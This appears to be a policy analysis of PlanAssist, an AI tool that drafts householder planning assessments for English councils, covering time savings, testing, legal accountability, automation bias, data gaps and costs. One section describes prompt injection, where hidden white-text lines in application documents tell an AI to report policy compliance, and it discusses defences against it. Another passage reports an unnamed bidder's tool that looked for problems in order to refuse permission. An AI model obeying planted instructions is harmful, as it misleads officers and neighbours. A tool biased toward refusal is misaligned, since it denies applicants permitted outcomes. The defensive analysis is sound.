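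| 58% | All on housing schemes | 5 | Never | 8 weeks |

So even a 20% saving eventually gets the owner's neighbours a four-week decision, while a 58% saving doesn't speed up their decisions if the council moves the officer to other work straight away. The government has promised both faster decisions and more time for housing schemes. In this example, the council can have both if it clears the queue first, because the officer then needs only 10.5 hours a week to keep up with new files and has 14.5 hours left over.

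If the software speeds up the work, a council could also cut posts to save money, and the queue may then stay as long as before. Benali Hamdache, an Islington councillor and London Assembly Member, asked the borough's planning department how it hoped to spend the extra income from a coming rise in planning fees. "It was technology rather than people," he told the Assembly's planning committee, according to Osley.

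Overtime could clear a queue like this once without AI, since twenty files at five hours each take 100 hours. But an officer with no spare capacity can't keep the queue short. If she takes two weeks' leave, ten more files pile up and she never catches up. With PlanAssist, she could clear those ten in about a week and a half. This is probably the best argument that cutting assessment time can lead to a lasting cut in decision time.

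Some of the waiting doesn't depend on the officer's queue. In the example, a week passes before the letters reach the neighbours. If the tool's check for missing documents helped the council get the letters delivered by 8 September, the earliest decision date would move from 5 October to 29 September. Those six days would matter far more to the owner than the 2.9 hours. But software can only point out that a drawing is missing, and an officer still has to ask for it and the applicant has to send it. A late site notice or a redrawn plan would also keep a case well above four weeks, however short the queue.

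### The 40% that councils saved with ordinary software

Camden and Barnet had tested two other new planning tools before APD: PlanX and the Back Office Planning System (BOPS). PlanX asks applicants simple questions and uses the answers to generate guidance or prepare an application, which officers then process in BOPS. Medway, Camden, Barnet and Lambeth tried the two together, and MHCLG's *A year of transforming England’s planning system* (2025) reports that this cut the time spent validating and assessing householder applications by 40%. In Lambeth, the saving was 35 minutes per application.

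MHCLG does not give the original time. If the 40% saving applies to Lambeth, the original time was 87.5 minutes (35 ÷ 0.4), and the new software cut it to 52.5. An hour and a half is not long for a complete assessment, so the figure may leave out the site visit and some of the writing. MHCLG gives no sample size or comparison group for these pilots either.

How much AI adds depends on which software the trial councils were using when they measured the 58%. The table applies that figure to Lambeth's times, on the assumption that both cover the same work.

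| Software | Minutes per application | Extra saving from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Older software | 87.5 | – |
| PlanX and BOPS | 52.5 | – |
| PlanAssist, if it saves 58% compared with older software | 36.8 | 15.8 minutes |
| PlanAssist, if it saves 58% compared with PlanX and BOPS | 22.1 | 30.5 minutes |

Across 151,900 householder decisions a year, the extra saving would equal the work of 24 to 47 full-time officers in England, where the estimated shortage is 2,660. If the average saving were 40% rather than 58%, and were measured against older software, AI would have added nothing to what PlanX and BOPS already offered.

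The higher estimate is probably too generous, because the products overlap. PlanX asks the applicant for facts about a home extension, while PlanAssist extracts them from the form and drawings. If a council already receives those facts as data from PlanX, the AI has less to find.

AI should help most with information that can't come from a form, such as neighbours' letters or the reasoning in an officer report. Greater Cambridge's planning service and the University of Liverpool built an AI model that summarised the comments on three draft planning documents in 16 minutes, a task that had previously taken 18.5 hours. But officers still read every comment, and a home extension may attract only one or two letters.

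AI may be making letters of objection longer. Mike Kiely of the Planning Officers Society told the London Assembly committee in October that he had asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot to write objections to a neighbour's new house. He said both produced four or five pages that sounded good but were "complete rubbish". Nissa Shahid of the engineering firm Arup said that residents can now buy an AI-generated objection for £99. Planning officers may therefore spend some of the time PlanAssist saves on dealing with text that other AI systems wrote.

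Ordinary software can reduce waiting times as well as planners' work. Doncaster Council used PlanX for pre-application advice, which developers and householders can seek before they apply. The form asks for everything the planners need at the start, and the time from a valid request to the council's answer fell from 50 days to 29, a 42% cut. However, the council doesn't have to wait 21 days for neighbours' comments before giving advice, as it does before deciding a planning application.

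PlanX was live in 16 councils at the end of 2025. In *Transforming planning with PlanX and new funding to help local planning authorities* (2026), MHCLG announced funding for more councils to adopt it. Lambeth would be a good place to find out what AI adds, because it has a published time saving from PlanX and BOPS and is now joining the PlanAssist trial.

### Testing accuracy on decided cases

To justify national use, a trial would have to measure accuracy and time, which need different tests. Applications that have already been decided are best for testing accuracy because the officer reached a decision without seeing the tool's draft. On a live case, the officer reads the draft first and may go along with it, so a high rate of agreement would be weaker evidence of accuracy.

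PlanAssist recommends that the council accept an application, accept it with conditions or decline it, according to Faculty's *How we’re building AI to help fix the English planning system*. An illustration in GadgetBond's *UK rolls out Google DeepMind's PlanAssist AI for housing decisions* (2026) shows an application form with a green stamp reading "PlanAssist Recommended Approval - for planner review". Testers can compare the recommendation with the decision, but they would also have to compare the conditions and reasons, since a draft can reach the right outcome from a wrong measurement.

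The tender singled out wrongful approvals as critical errors, but a tool can also be too strict. Kiely told the committee that he had advised an unnamed California-based company bidding for the government contract. Its system processed three or four applications, and he thought it had a "personality" that looked for a problem and then used it to refuse permission. When he raised this, the company told him the system would learn. He did not suggest that this system was PlanAssist, and so few cases are weak evidence of bias.

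Still, an overall score could easily hide such a bias. Suppose officers approved 900 of 1,000 applications and refused 100. A tool that recommended refusing all of those 100 and one in ten of the 900 would agree with the officers 91% of the time, but 90 of its 190 recommended refusals would be wrong. MHCLG would need to publish separate figures for wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals.

Camden's 100 applications are too few for this, because at the national approval rate only about ten would be refusals. The developers have also had access to these applications, so they are no longer a fair test.

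PlanAssist would have to assess about 300 refused applications without a mistake to show, with 95% confidence, that it wrongly recommends approval in fewer than 1% of the cases that officers refuse. Reaching 300 refusals takes around 3,000 householder applications. The tender required the larger group of councils to handle at least 50,000 applications a year. If half of those are householder applications, the councils refuse about 2,500 of them a year and would reach 300 in just over six weeks.

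The testers would have to choose cases carefully and give the tool the policies in force on the date of each decision. National policy changed in August 2026, so an officer might rightly have refused an extension in July that the new policy favours. A second officer, who had seen neither the draft nor the original decision, should review cases where the tool and the original officer disagreed, because the tool will sometimes have been right.

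### Timing live cases

Only live applications can show how much time the tool saves in ordinary work. Milton Keynes City Council's pilot of Valon, another AI planning tool, is a useful model for measuring this. According to the Local Government Association's *Milton Keynes City Council and Valon*, the council collected evidence throughout the pilot from officers' timesheets and its register of applications. Timesheets record assessment time, and the register gives the dates needed to calculate decision time.

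Timesheets can also record work that a demonstration leaves out. Valon was not connected to Arcus, the council's case management software, so officers had to take extra manual steps to move between the two. The officers still chose to keep using Valon after the pilot, and the council bought a one-year licence. That suggests they found it useful, though it doesn't show how much time they saved.

Each council in the PlanAssist trial could assign new householder applications at random, half to officers using the tool and half to officers working as usual. The difference in average hours would show how much assessment time the tool saves, after counting the time officers spend correcting drafts. A comparison with the previous year would be much less reliable, because national policy and the delegation rules have changed since then and AI-written objections may be adding to officers' reading.

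Random assignment within a council doesn't work as well for decision time. If officers finish half of their cases faster, they reach the other half sooner too, so the comparison underestimates the benefit. MHCLG could get round this by starting the 12 new councils in random order over several months and comparing those that have the tool with those still waiting for it. It would have to record how many weeks each case took from valid application to decision, because the share decided "on time" also counts cases decided within an agreed extension.

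MHCLG could also publish how often officers at each council overrule the draft and how many refusals applicants overturn on appeal. The London Assembly may get some answers sooner. Its planning committee continued its investigation of AI in planning in late November, and was due to question planners from Lambeth and from Barnet, which has tested PlanAssist since May.

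## Who is responsible for the decision, and how errors are caught

The government promised in *AI tool to slash planning decision times* that an officer would approve every assessment and that people "will remain the final decision makers". MHCLG added that the officer's role in weighing a case "will not change".

The officer would be legally responsible even without this promise. It is harder to know whether an officer who works from a finished draft will notice any errors in it, and what happens to the owner or the neighbour if she doesn't.

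### What the law requires of the officer

Under the UK government's *Town and Country Planning (Discharge of Local Planning Authority Functions) (England) Regulations* (2026), officers decide householder applications, with a few narrow exceptions. An application can still go to committee if it is for an extension that also needs listed building consent, or if it comes from a councillor or a member of the council's staff.

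PlanAssist can't lawfully take the decision because software is not an officer. The regulations also forbid a council from limiting the officer's discretion over how to decide a case. The government probably meant this to prevent interference by councillors, but a council that told its staff to follow PlanAssist's recommendation would probably break it too.

Foot Anstey warns that the courts could quash a decision taken by the wrong decision-maker. If an officer signed drafts without opening them, a neighbour could argue that the officer had not taken a decision. No English court appears to have ruled on that argument in a case about an AI planning tool.

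The officer must also consider the development plan and everything else relevant to the case, but doesn't necessarily have to read every page. In *National Association of Health Stores v Department of Health* (2005), the Court of Appeal accepted that a minister may rely on officials' summaries, as long as they include everything the law requires him to consider. An officer could probably rely on an AI summary on the same terms. But the decision's lawfulness would then depend on the summary being complete, and the officer can't check that from the summary alone.

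Finally, the Openness of Local Government Bodies Regulations 2014 require an officer who grants permission under delegated powers to keep a written record of the reasons, usually the officer report. PlanAssist can write fluent reasons for either approval or refusal, which makes the record easy to produce. But the reasons are supposed to be the officer's own, and a reader can't tell from a paragraph about the character of the street whether the officer considered the issue or just left the tool's text in.

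The RICS Land Journal, published by the surveyors' professional body, also says that members must verify AI output themselves and that software providers carry no legal liability for false statements in that output. MHCLG may have remedies against Google under its contract, but the owner and the neighbour are not parties to that contract.

### The owner can appeal, but the neighbour can't

An owner whose householder application is refused has 12 weeks to appeal to the Planning Inspectorate. Appealing is free, and the inspector considers the proposal afresh, so they can overturn a refusal based on a misread drawing, though this takes several months.

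The owner can no longer add new evidence in most appeals on applications made since 1 April 2026. Inspectors use only the material that the council considered, according to *Planning bulletin Feb 26* (2026). If the draft got the depth of her extension wrong, she can still point to the drawing, which the council already had. But she can't add a daylight study to disprove a false claim that the extension would darken the neighbour's kitchen, because she would have needed to submit it with the application, before she knew what the tool would get wrong.

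The same restriction should make councils careful about refusals. The officer report is a large part of the council's case, so if an officer accepts weak reasons from the draft, they reach the inspector largely unchanged. An inspector can also order a council to pay the owner's costs if the council behaved unreasonably, for example by refusing permission on grounds it can't support.

A neighbour has no right of appeal against an approval. She can ask the High Court for a judicial review, normally within six weeks of the permission, but the court considers only whether the decision was lawful, not whether the extension is a good idea.

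In the invented example from the account of the tool's design, an extension is 4.2 metres deep but the tool reads it as 3.85. A court can quash a decision that rests on a mistake about an established fact, if the mistake played a material part in the reasoning. The depth on the drawing is that kind of fact, so the neighbour has a respectable case. But she first has to compare the officer report with the drawings and find the error, within six weeks. Even then, the court must normally refuse to quash the permission if the outcome would very likely have been much the same without the mistake, and the council would argue that it would have forgiven 20 centimetres. If she wins, the council decides the application again and may still approve it, with the correct depth in the report.

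She would find it harder to prove that the officer hadn't read the draft. The tool's log could help, if it records when the officer opened the draft and what they changed. A council facing judicial review has a duty to be candid with the court, and it would struggle to explain an approval signed 40 seconds after the draft appeared.

Judicial review is also expensive. In environmental claims, the courts normally limit what an individual pays towards the other side's costs to £5,000, but they must pay their own lawyers too. Complaining to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman is free, and the Ombudsman can recommend a payment if the council was at fault, but it can't cancel the permission.

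Applicants can therefore have a wrongful refusal fully reconsidered for free, but a wrongful approval usually gets no second review. Until October, neighbours in many areas could ask a councillor to call the application in to committee, but the new regulations have ended that for ordinary extensions. This difference is a good reason to hold PlanAssist to a stricter standard on approvals than on refusals, even though refusals are the errors applicants will complain about.

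### When a person is meaningfully involved

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote data protection law's rules on automated decisions, and the new rules have applied since February 2026. They treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. They cover decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, which probably includes refusing someone permission to extend their house.

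Under the old rules, an organisation could make such a decision automatically only with the person's explicit consent, for a contract with her, or under specific legal authority. The 2025 Act generally allows it if the organisation tells her about the decision and lets her comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information, such as health data, and could easily apply to a home extension, because families often explain that a downstairs bathroom is for a disabled child or an elderly parent.

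The Act doesn't fully define meaningful involvement, but it lets ministers add detail through regulations. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had already set out a sensible test in its guidance on the old rules. Under that test, a token check doesn't count, and the reviewer must weigh the recommendation against the other available information and have the authority and competence to overturn it.

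The table applies these tests to three ways of using PlanAssist. The courts have not settled these questions, so the table shows the most likely answers.

| What the officer does | Meaningful involvement? | Lawful planning decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the draft against the drawings and letters, and is free to overrule it | Yes | Yes |
| Reads only the draft and signs it | Doubtful | Only if the draft leaves out nothing important |
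| Approves 30 drafts at once without opening them | No | Probably not |

Data protection law would thus allow a council to fully automate many decisions on home extensions, if it offered the safeguards. Planning law is now the stronger protection because it requires an officer to decide.

Under the Equality Act 2010, a council also has a separate duty to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity, and it can't hand this duty to a supplier. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of facial recognition, partly because the force had never tried to satisfy itself that the software was free of racial or sex bias. The manufacturer had kept details of the software confidential, but the court held that this did not excuse the force.

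Councils using PlanAssist are in a similar position. They would want to know, for example, whether the tool gives less weight to an objection in poor English than to the same point written well, or overlooks a covering letter explaining that an extension is deeper than usual to fit a wheelchair. The first is fairly easy to test by rewriting the same objection at several levels of fluency and comparing the drafts the tool produces. MHCLG says that human rights obligations are central to the design and that it is working with the Planning Inspectorate and other experts, but it does not appear to have published any such test.

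### Who has to declare that they used AI

The Planning Inspectorate has the clearest rules on disclosure, which it first published in September 2024 and simplified in February 2026. *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence* (2024) requires anyone who sends the Inspectorate material to declare any use of AI to draft or substantially rewrite text, produce a summary or analysis, or alter images. Spellcheckers and formatting tools don't count. A short statement naming the tool, what it did and what checks the person made is enough. The "golden rule" is that whoever uses AI is responsible for the accuracy of the result. Improper use could count as unreasonable behaviour, which can lead to an order for costs.

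In national infrastructure cases, inspectors can reject a submission for undeclared use of AI, according to TLT's *Infrastructure planning blog 41*. Some councils have similar rules for applicants. Mid Devon District Council's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Planning Submissions* asks for a declaration if AI had a material role and leaves responsibility with the applicant or agent.

The Inspectorate wrote its rules mainly for appellants, objectors and their consultants. Read literally, they also cover a council that sends an inspector an officer report drafted by PlanAssist, because the tool drafts text and produces analysis. An owner who appeals a refusal might then learn that AI had helped to write the reasons, but a neighbour unhappy with an approval cannot appeal and so would get no statement that AI was used.

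She might look for an algorithmic transparency record instead. Central government departments must publish these for tools that significantly influence decisions about the public, while councils are only encouraged to. Extract has no record, and its developers consider it exempt. The same exemption can't apply to PlanAssist, because its whole purpose is to assist decisions that affect the public, but MHCLG does not appear to have published a record for it either. The lack of a record was defensible while officers tested PlanAssist on old cases, as they did in Camden, but it will be much harder to defend once councils use the tool on live applications.

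Residents can't count on their councils to tell them how AI is being used. Worthy, Horvath and colleagues (2026) found that London's boroughs vary in how open they are about AI. Eleven had published a strategy or similar document, four had an oversight board, and three more boards were planned. Freedom of information requests were one of the most common ways to find out about a borough's use of AI, including Camden's use of PlanAssist. The Scottish Government's planning appeals division has committed to logging its AI tools in a public register and having staff approve any AI output before using it, according to the government's *Planning and Environmental Appeals*.

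Councils may get more help with what to ask suppliers. In May 2026, the ICO's chief executive, Paul Arnold, promised ministers that it would publish a resource on data protection checks for public bodies buying off-the-shelf AI tools, according to Lepper (2026), in *Information watchdog to publish guidance for councils on procuring AI*. He also planned guidance on AI agents, which may matter more for PlanAssist because MHCLG commissioned the tool specially and it reportedly relies on teams of agents. Councils still can't assume that MHCLG has done all the checking for them.

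### Saving time and checking every line

The main objection to PlanAssist is that it saves time by sparing officers from reading and writing everything themselves, but is supposed to be safe because those officers check everything.

Suppose an officer spends five hours on a typical extension application: one hour finding the policies and constraints, one reading the drawings and letters, one weighing up the proposal and two writing the report. Larter and Thacker put PlanAssist's time saving at up to 58%, or 2.9 hours here. If it did all the searching and writing, it would save three hours, so a net saving of 2.9 hours would leave the officer six minutes to check the draft. If checking took longer, she could reach that saving only by spending less time reading the drawings and letters or weighing up the proposal.

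These hours are invented, and an officer who spends longer on paperwork would have more time for checking. But a smaller saving would be more reassuring, because at 40% the officer in this example would have a full hour to check.

Experiments in other professions suggest that people are bad at catching an AI system's mistakes, even when they know it makes them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases with diagnostic advice from a language model. Half the doctors got sound advice throughout. For the others, the researchers planted errors in three of the cases. All the doctors had been trained to use AI and were free to ignore the advice, but the second group's diagnostic accuracy averaged about 73%, against 85% for the first.

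Experience helps people catch an AI system's errors, but less than one would hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to score breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct score 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Many councils give applications for home extensions to junior planners, whose inexperience would make them the wrong people to check the AI's drafts.

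In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) found something similar with longer written work. They gave management consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. About 84% of those working without the model reached the right answer, compared with 60–70% of those using it.

Today's models are far better than the ones in these studies and would make fewer mistakes, but this may also make officers worse at catching those that remain. In an experiment on searching images of luggage, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. An officer who has read 200 good drafts in a row is also looking for something that rarely appears.

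None of these experiments involved planning officers. The closest evidence is in *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (Malmqvist and Barber, 2026), which describes a different tool that sorts planning documents and finds personal information in them. Barber works for Arcus Global, which sells planning software to councils. In a controlled test, users accepted 92% of the tool's suggestions, and the median time per document fell from 65 seconds to 35. The high acceptance rate could mean that the suggestions were good or that users accepted them without checking them properly. The tool's F1 scores were 0.84 for extracting titles and 0.88 for extracting dates. These are a little low for a 92% acceptance rate, but the F1 scores and the acceptance rate don't cover the same things, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

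### Why checking can be faster than reading

The best reply to the objection is that checking an answer is often much quicker than finding it. An officer may need several minutes to work out which of a dozen drawings gives the depth of an extension. If the draft links "4.2 metres" to the correct place on the drawing, she can confirm it in seconds. She still checks everything that matters, but spends less time searching.

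Experiments support this. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. People relied less on bad advice when explanations made a wrong answer easy to spot, but explanations made little difference when checking them took as much effort as solving the maze. Burges Salmon's *Artificial Intelligence in Planning* makes a similar practical point, that citations to the source material matter because AI sometimes produces false or biased results.

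An officer could catch the misread depth if PlanAssist's citation linked to the drawing, but not if it linked only to the policy. Citations also can't direct the officer to anything the draft left out. Flagging the points that need judgement is useful too, but an officer in a hurry may treat unflagged points as settled.

MHCLG could measure how well officers check the tool's drafts by planting errors in them. It could take drafts for applications that have already been decided, put one known mistake into each of 300, mix these with sound drafts, and ask officers in the trial councils to review them all at their normal pace. This would show the share of errors that officers catch to within about five percentage points. It would be a better measure of safety than how often officers overrule the tool on live cases, because a low overrule rate could mean either that the drafts are excellent or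 that officers are not reading them.

A simpler safeguard is to ask the officer for a provisional view on the main question, such as the effect on the conservation area, before the draft appears. This would take a few minutes per case and create a record that the officer had thought about the question independently, which could help the council in court.

### When the summary leaves out a good objection

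A summary of a neighbour's letter could easily omit something important. Suppose a neighbour writes four pages, mostly about parking during the building work and the value of the house next door, but mentions on the third page that the proposed side window would look straight into her daughter's bedroom. A summary that reports "concerns about parking and property value" is accurate but incomplete, and it leads the officer to dismiss the letter. Loss of privacy is a valid planning objection, and a council that ignores one risks having its permission quashed.

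Letters written with AI make this more likely, because some hide a good point in several pages of padding, and others contain no good point, which teaches officers not to look for one.

The safeguard takes little time for home extensions, because most attract only a handful of letters and an officer can read them all. Reading two letters of four pages might take ten minutes of the 2.1 hours that remain in the earlier example after a 58% saving. The summary is then useful as a checklist but saves hardly any time. If the government extends the tool to larger schemes, such as a housing estate with 400 objections, officers would have a stronger reason to rely on the summary.

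Where officers rely on summaries, the tool could list every point raised, including those it classes as irrelevant, with a link to the letter each came from. Councils could also show objectors the list before the decision, since someone who wrote about a bedroom window, for example, would be the first to notice if that point were missing.

### Documents written to steer the model

PlanAssist reads documents from people who want a particular outcome. An applicant or their agent could attempt what security researchers call prompt injection by adding a line of white text to the design statement that tells any AI system to report that the proposal meets the daylight policy. The officer would not see the line, but the software that extracts text from the PDF would pick it up, and the model may treat it as an instruction.

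People have already tried hiding instructions to AI in documents where less money was at stake. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia found 17 research papers from 14 institutions that contained instructions, in white text or tiny type, for AI reviewers to be positive. An extension can add tens of thousands of pounds to the value of a house. Objectors have as much opportunity as applicants to hide instructions in what they submit.

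Writing about Extract in June, Google said that running Gemini on its cloud platform allows the government to mitigate risks like prompt injection, but it gave no test results. Extract is easier to protect anyway, because it mostly reads old orders from the council's own files, and an order written in 1981 would not contain instructions meant for a language model.

Some features of PlanAssist's reported design should help. An agent whose only job is to return the depth of a wall in metres can't easily be manipulated into recommending approval, as long as the software accepts only a number from it, but it can still be manipulated into returning the wrong number. Malmqvist and Barber's system turns PDF pages into images before the model processes them, which removes truly invisible text, although very small or faint text may survive. With little computing and no AI, software can also compare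 the words on the visible page with the words in the file and alert the officer to any difference.

None of this stops someone from influencing the model with text that anyone can read. A long, confident statement that the extension "fully complies with all relevant policies" could sway a model, as it might a tired officer. The defence is to take facts from the drawings and treat the applicant's conclusions as claims. The Planning Inspectorate also warns that AI can create fake evidence, such as an altered photograph of the street. A site visit is still the best check for this.

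### Personal data in planning files

Councils must publish planning applications but protect the personal information in them, so staff go through the files and black out signatures, phone numbers, email addresses and sometimes medical details. This work is tedious and well suited to AI. The Planning Inspectorate has also looked into AI tools for it, according to UKAuthority's *Planning Inspectorate explores use of AI* (2025).

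Malmqvist and Barber tested their tool on 440 documents from two councils. It found 96% of the personal information overall, ranging from 92% of signatures to 99% of email addresses. A document often contains several items of personal information, which makes it more likely that at least one will be missed. If each document had five items and the tool had a 4% chance of missing each one, about 18% of documents would have at least one left in.

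The tool redacts an item only after a person confirms it, which prevents the tool from removing too much. This check doesn't catch items the tool missed, since they never appear on the list for review. To catch those, a council needs someone to look at the page itself, at least for documents likely to contain health information. After confirmation, the system deletes the underlying text instead of drawing a black box over it, so nobody can copy the words from the published file.

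PlanAssist has to read the files before anyone redacts them, so a neighbour who mentions her illness in a letter has unknowingly sent that information to an AI system run by a supplier. This can be lawful, but councils should be able to tell her where the data goes, how long the supplier keeps it and whether anyone uses it to develop the tool. Under the tender terms, MHCLG owns any training data made from planning decisions, so it will have to decide how much personal information stays in that data.

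### What the London Assembly has heard

The London Assembly, which scrutinises the Mayor, has so far carried out the most sustained public questioning of these tools. Its planning committee set up the investigation described in the Assembly's *How is AI being used in planning in London?*.

The October session produced more warnings than measurements. Nobody has counted the AI-written objections that officers receive, and the account of an over-strict system rested on a handful of cases. Benali Hamdache's remark about spending on technology instead of staff bears most directly on safety. If councils use the tool to employ fewer planners, there will be less time for the checks that the government's assurance relies on. The committee would learn more from Barnet's planners, who could say how long they spend on a draft and how often they find something wrong with it.

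In September the London Assembly agreed a motion asking the Mayor to work with councils to lobby against the national delegation scheme, which affects who makes planning decisions. According to the Assembly's *Protect Councillor 'call-in' powers for local decisions* (2026), critics had called the plans "draconian". The government still went ahead with them. Carl Cashman of the Local Government Association said councillors feared for their democratic mandate, Eichler reported.

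These complaints are about officers replacing councillors, not AI, and most applications for extensions never went to committee. But AI tools have arrived at the same time as this shift to officers, and a resident who has lost the option of a public committee meeting has more reason to care whether the officer read her letter.

### Near-instant decisions

MHCLG's long-term goal is "near instant processing for routine decisions". In the post that states this goal, it also promised that every application would be considered on its merits and that a human planning officer would always be involved.

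Both can be true if "processing" means producing the draft. PlanAssist could have an assessment ready minutes after the last comment arrives, and an officer could decide that afternoon, with neighbours still getting their 21 days to comment. It would be a problem if the officer's part were also meant to be near-instant. England's 151,900 householder decisions a year need the equivalent of about 190 full-time officers at 2.1 hours each, but only about 15 at ten minutes each. That saving would be tempting for a council short of money, but ten minutes is barely enough to open the drawings and read the letters, and an officer working at that pace all day would be unlikely to notice the rare bad draft.

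To remove the officer from the decision, the government would have to change the regulations it brought into force on 31 October. Data protection law would no longer be much of an obstacle in most cases.

Permitted development rights are a more honest way to give instant answers on simple extensions, and the planning system has used them for decades. If a proposal can be decided by measurement alone, the government can write the measurements into these rights, and the owner needs no application, officer or AI draft. Parliament and the public can then debate the rule openly. Most of the remaining applications are required because someone thought that the neighbours should have a say or that the effect on the street needed judgement, and it is strange to want near-instant decisions on those.

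## What national use from 2027 requires

In a trial with 15 councils, the developers can deal with missing data and awkward software one council at a time. That will be much harder in a national rollout, which would cover 317 planning authorities according to Hall's invitation to bidders. The biggest gap is in the data on planning constraints, because PlanAssist can't warn an officer about a restriction that nobody has recorded digitally.

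### When the map has gaps

In April 2026 the national Planning Data platform had data from over 100 councils, according to MHCLG. That is roughly a third of the 348 authorities that i.AI expects to publish data. At the end of 2025, a government fund was helping 122 councils to publish theirs.

The platform has most conservation areas but at most about a fifth of tree preservation orders. It probably covers conservation areas so well because it also uses boundaries collected by Historic England, the national heritage body.

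An automated constraint check compares the red line around the site with the boundaries and trees in the data, and lists any that overlap the site. The list is empty when the site has no restrictions, but also when the council has never published the order that covers it.

For example, a council might have protected an oak in 1974 with an order that exists only on paper. PlanAssist would find no protected trees near a proposed extension, so its draft would include nothing to protect the oak's roots. If the officer relied on the draft and approved the plans, the council might be unable to save the tree, because full planning permission normally allows an owner to cut a protected tree as far as the building work requires, without separate consent.

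The tool therefore needs three possible results: restricted, unrestricted and unknown. It should report "unrestricted" only if the council has confirmed that its records of that type are complete. MHCLG does not appear to have explained how PlanAssist handles missing records. Many councils have digital maps that they haven't published on the platform, so connecting PlanAssist to those maps may be the quickest way to fill some of the gaps.

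### The proposed standard for planning applications

Data about applications is also inconsistent. MHCLG is consulting from 18 November to 30 December 2026 on England's first mandatory data standard for planning applications. The standard would define what information each application must contain and how to structure it. Websites that people use to apply would have to supply the data in this form, and councils would have to process and publish it in the same form. The first version would cover the most common types of application at submission and decision.

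The legal powers come from the Levelling-up and Regeneration Act 2023. Section 84 lets ministers require councils to follow approved standards when they process planning data. Local Digital's *Digital Planning Policy and Legislation* lists related powers over how people provide data to councils, what councils publish and which software they use. The government first used the planning data powers in spring 2026, for data about local plans, according to MHCLG's *Data standards* (2026).

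An earlier government project gives good reason to make the standard compulsory. According to Digital Land's *Single register of planning*, the project team doubted that another voluntary standard would bring in data from every authority. They also found that programs that copy data from councils' websites were fragile and expensive to maintain.

The consultation document proposes a timetable, but MHCLG still has to consider the responses and finalise the regulations, so the standard is unlikely to become law before 2027. In August, software suppliers were already waiting for a date, according to notes from the Open Data Standards Community (2026), a group of councils, suppliers and officials working on the standard.

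The group's tests suggest that councils will need time to comply. It analysed 21 real applications from six authorities but produced only 16 sets of submission data, because the other five application forms weren't public. By August, two of the 16 had passed its automated checks. The site boundaries were still inside plans and other documents.

MHCLG proposes to judge compliance at first by the data that councils publish openly, according to the group's July notes, so a council could pass before all its internal data meets the standard. Councils could use PlanAssist before then because it can read forms and drawings, but structured data would remove some opportunities for error.

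### The depth of an extension as data

The invented extension from the account of the tool's design was 4.2 metres deep measured externally and 3.85 metres internally, and the council's limit was 4 metres. The table compares reading the depth from the drawing with receiving it in a separate field. That field is hypothetical because the first version of the standard follows the current application forms, and applicants using the ordinary householder form have to describe the work but not give its depth.

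| | Line on a drawing | Structured field |
|---|---|---|
| What the council receives | A PDF showing 4.2 m and 3.85 m | "Depth from original rear wall, measured outside: 4.2 m" |
| Choosing the right measurement | The AI or the officer has to do it | The applicant follows the definition |
| If the depth is missing | Someone has to notice and ask for it | The website can reject the form straight away |
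| Checking the 4-metre limit | AI reads the drawing, then compares | Simple arithmetic |
| Most likely error | The AI picks the inside depth | The applicant enters the wrong number |

The drawing would still matter, because the permission normally requires the owner to build what the drawing shows. An applicant might also enter 3.85 by mistake, or to get under the limit. The field is therefore most useful as a check on the drawing.

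If applicants enter the wrong depth 3% of the time and PlanAssist misreads 1% of drawings, the two depths will differ in about 4% of cases, and an officer can check those. Both will be wrong in 0.03% of cases if the errors are independent, compared with 1% if the council relies on the AI alone. The real benefit would be smaller, because an applicant and the AI could make the same mistake, such as using the inside depth.

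### Connecting to councils' software

An application usually passes from a submission service, such as the Planning Portal, into the council's own planning software, according to MHCLG's *Testing new planning data standards with industry* (2026). PlanAssist has to get the form, drawings and letters out of that software and put the finished report back in. DSIT's tender required this integration. Without it, officers would have to copy and paste between the two systems, which would take up some of the time PlanAssist saves them.

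Five main suppliers provide this software, so the developers don't need to build 317 connections from scratch. But councils set up the same product in different ways. When Leeds, Salford, Redbridge and Dorset compared their records with the proposed standard, they found gaps. They could fix some by changing their own settings, but others required new features from the supplier. They also found that some information was stored only in PDFs and that councils interpreted some terms differently.

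Past decisions are a particular problem because PlanAssist is supposed to find the relevant ones. Dorset's records contained 58,144 links between applications for 3,576 cases, an average of 16 each. One case had 210 links, going back to 1974. The tool would have to identify which of these past applications are relevant to a proposed extension.

Labels are also unreliable. Badii and colleagues found that labels vary between councils and even between the staff who enter them. Of 4.7 million application descriptions that seemed to propose new housing, only 2.3 million related to unique new homes. A search for similar extensions could make the same kind of error if it relied on labels instead of the documents.

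PlanX and BOPS don't draft the assessment, so a council could use PlanAssist alongside them. But PlanAssist will mostly have to work with commercial software such as Idox and Arcus, because only four councils were piloting BOPS, an alternative to those products, at the end of 2025.

### Who pays after the trial

MHCLG is funding PlanAssist through its £8.2 million contract with Google Cloud. Before VAT, this comes to about £21,800 for each of the 317 authorities, including the cost of developing the tool. The contract's initial term ends on 4 August 2028, and it does not renew automatically. MHCLG does not appear to have said whether councils will have to pay after that.

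The cost of running the AI models is unknown. At an assumed £5 per application, it would be about £760,000 a year for England's 151,900 householder decisions. At £20 an hour, £5 pays for 15 minutes of an officer's time, which is almost exactly the lower estimate of the time AI would save on top of PlanX and BOPS. If the tool saved hours per case, the charge would be small compared with the saving. MHCLG would also have to pay for support, security and keeping up with changes to councils' policies and software.

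A council that cuts planning posts because the tool is free takes a risk. If MHCLG later began to charge for it, the council might no longer have enough planners to manage without it.

### Could MHCLG replace Gemini?

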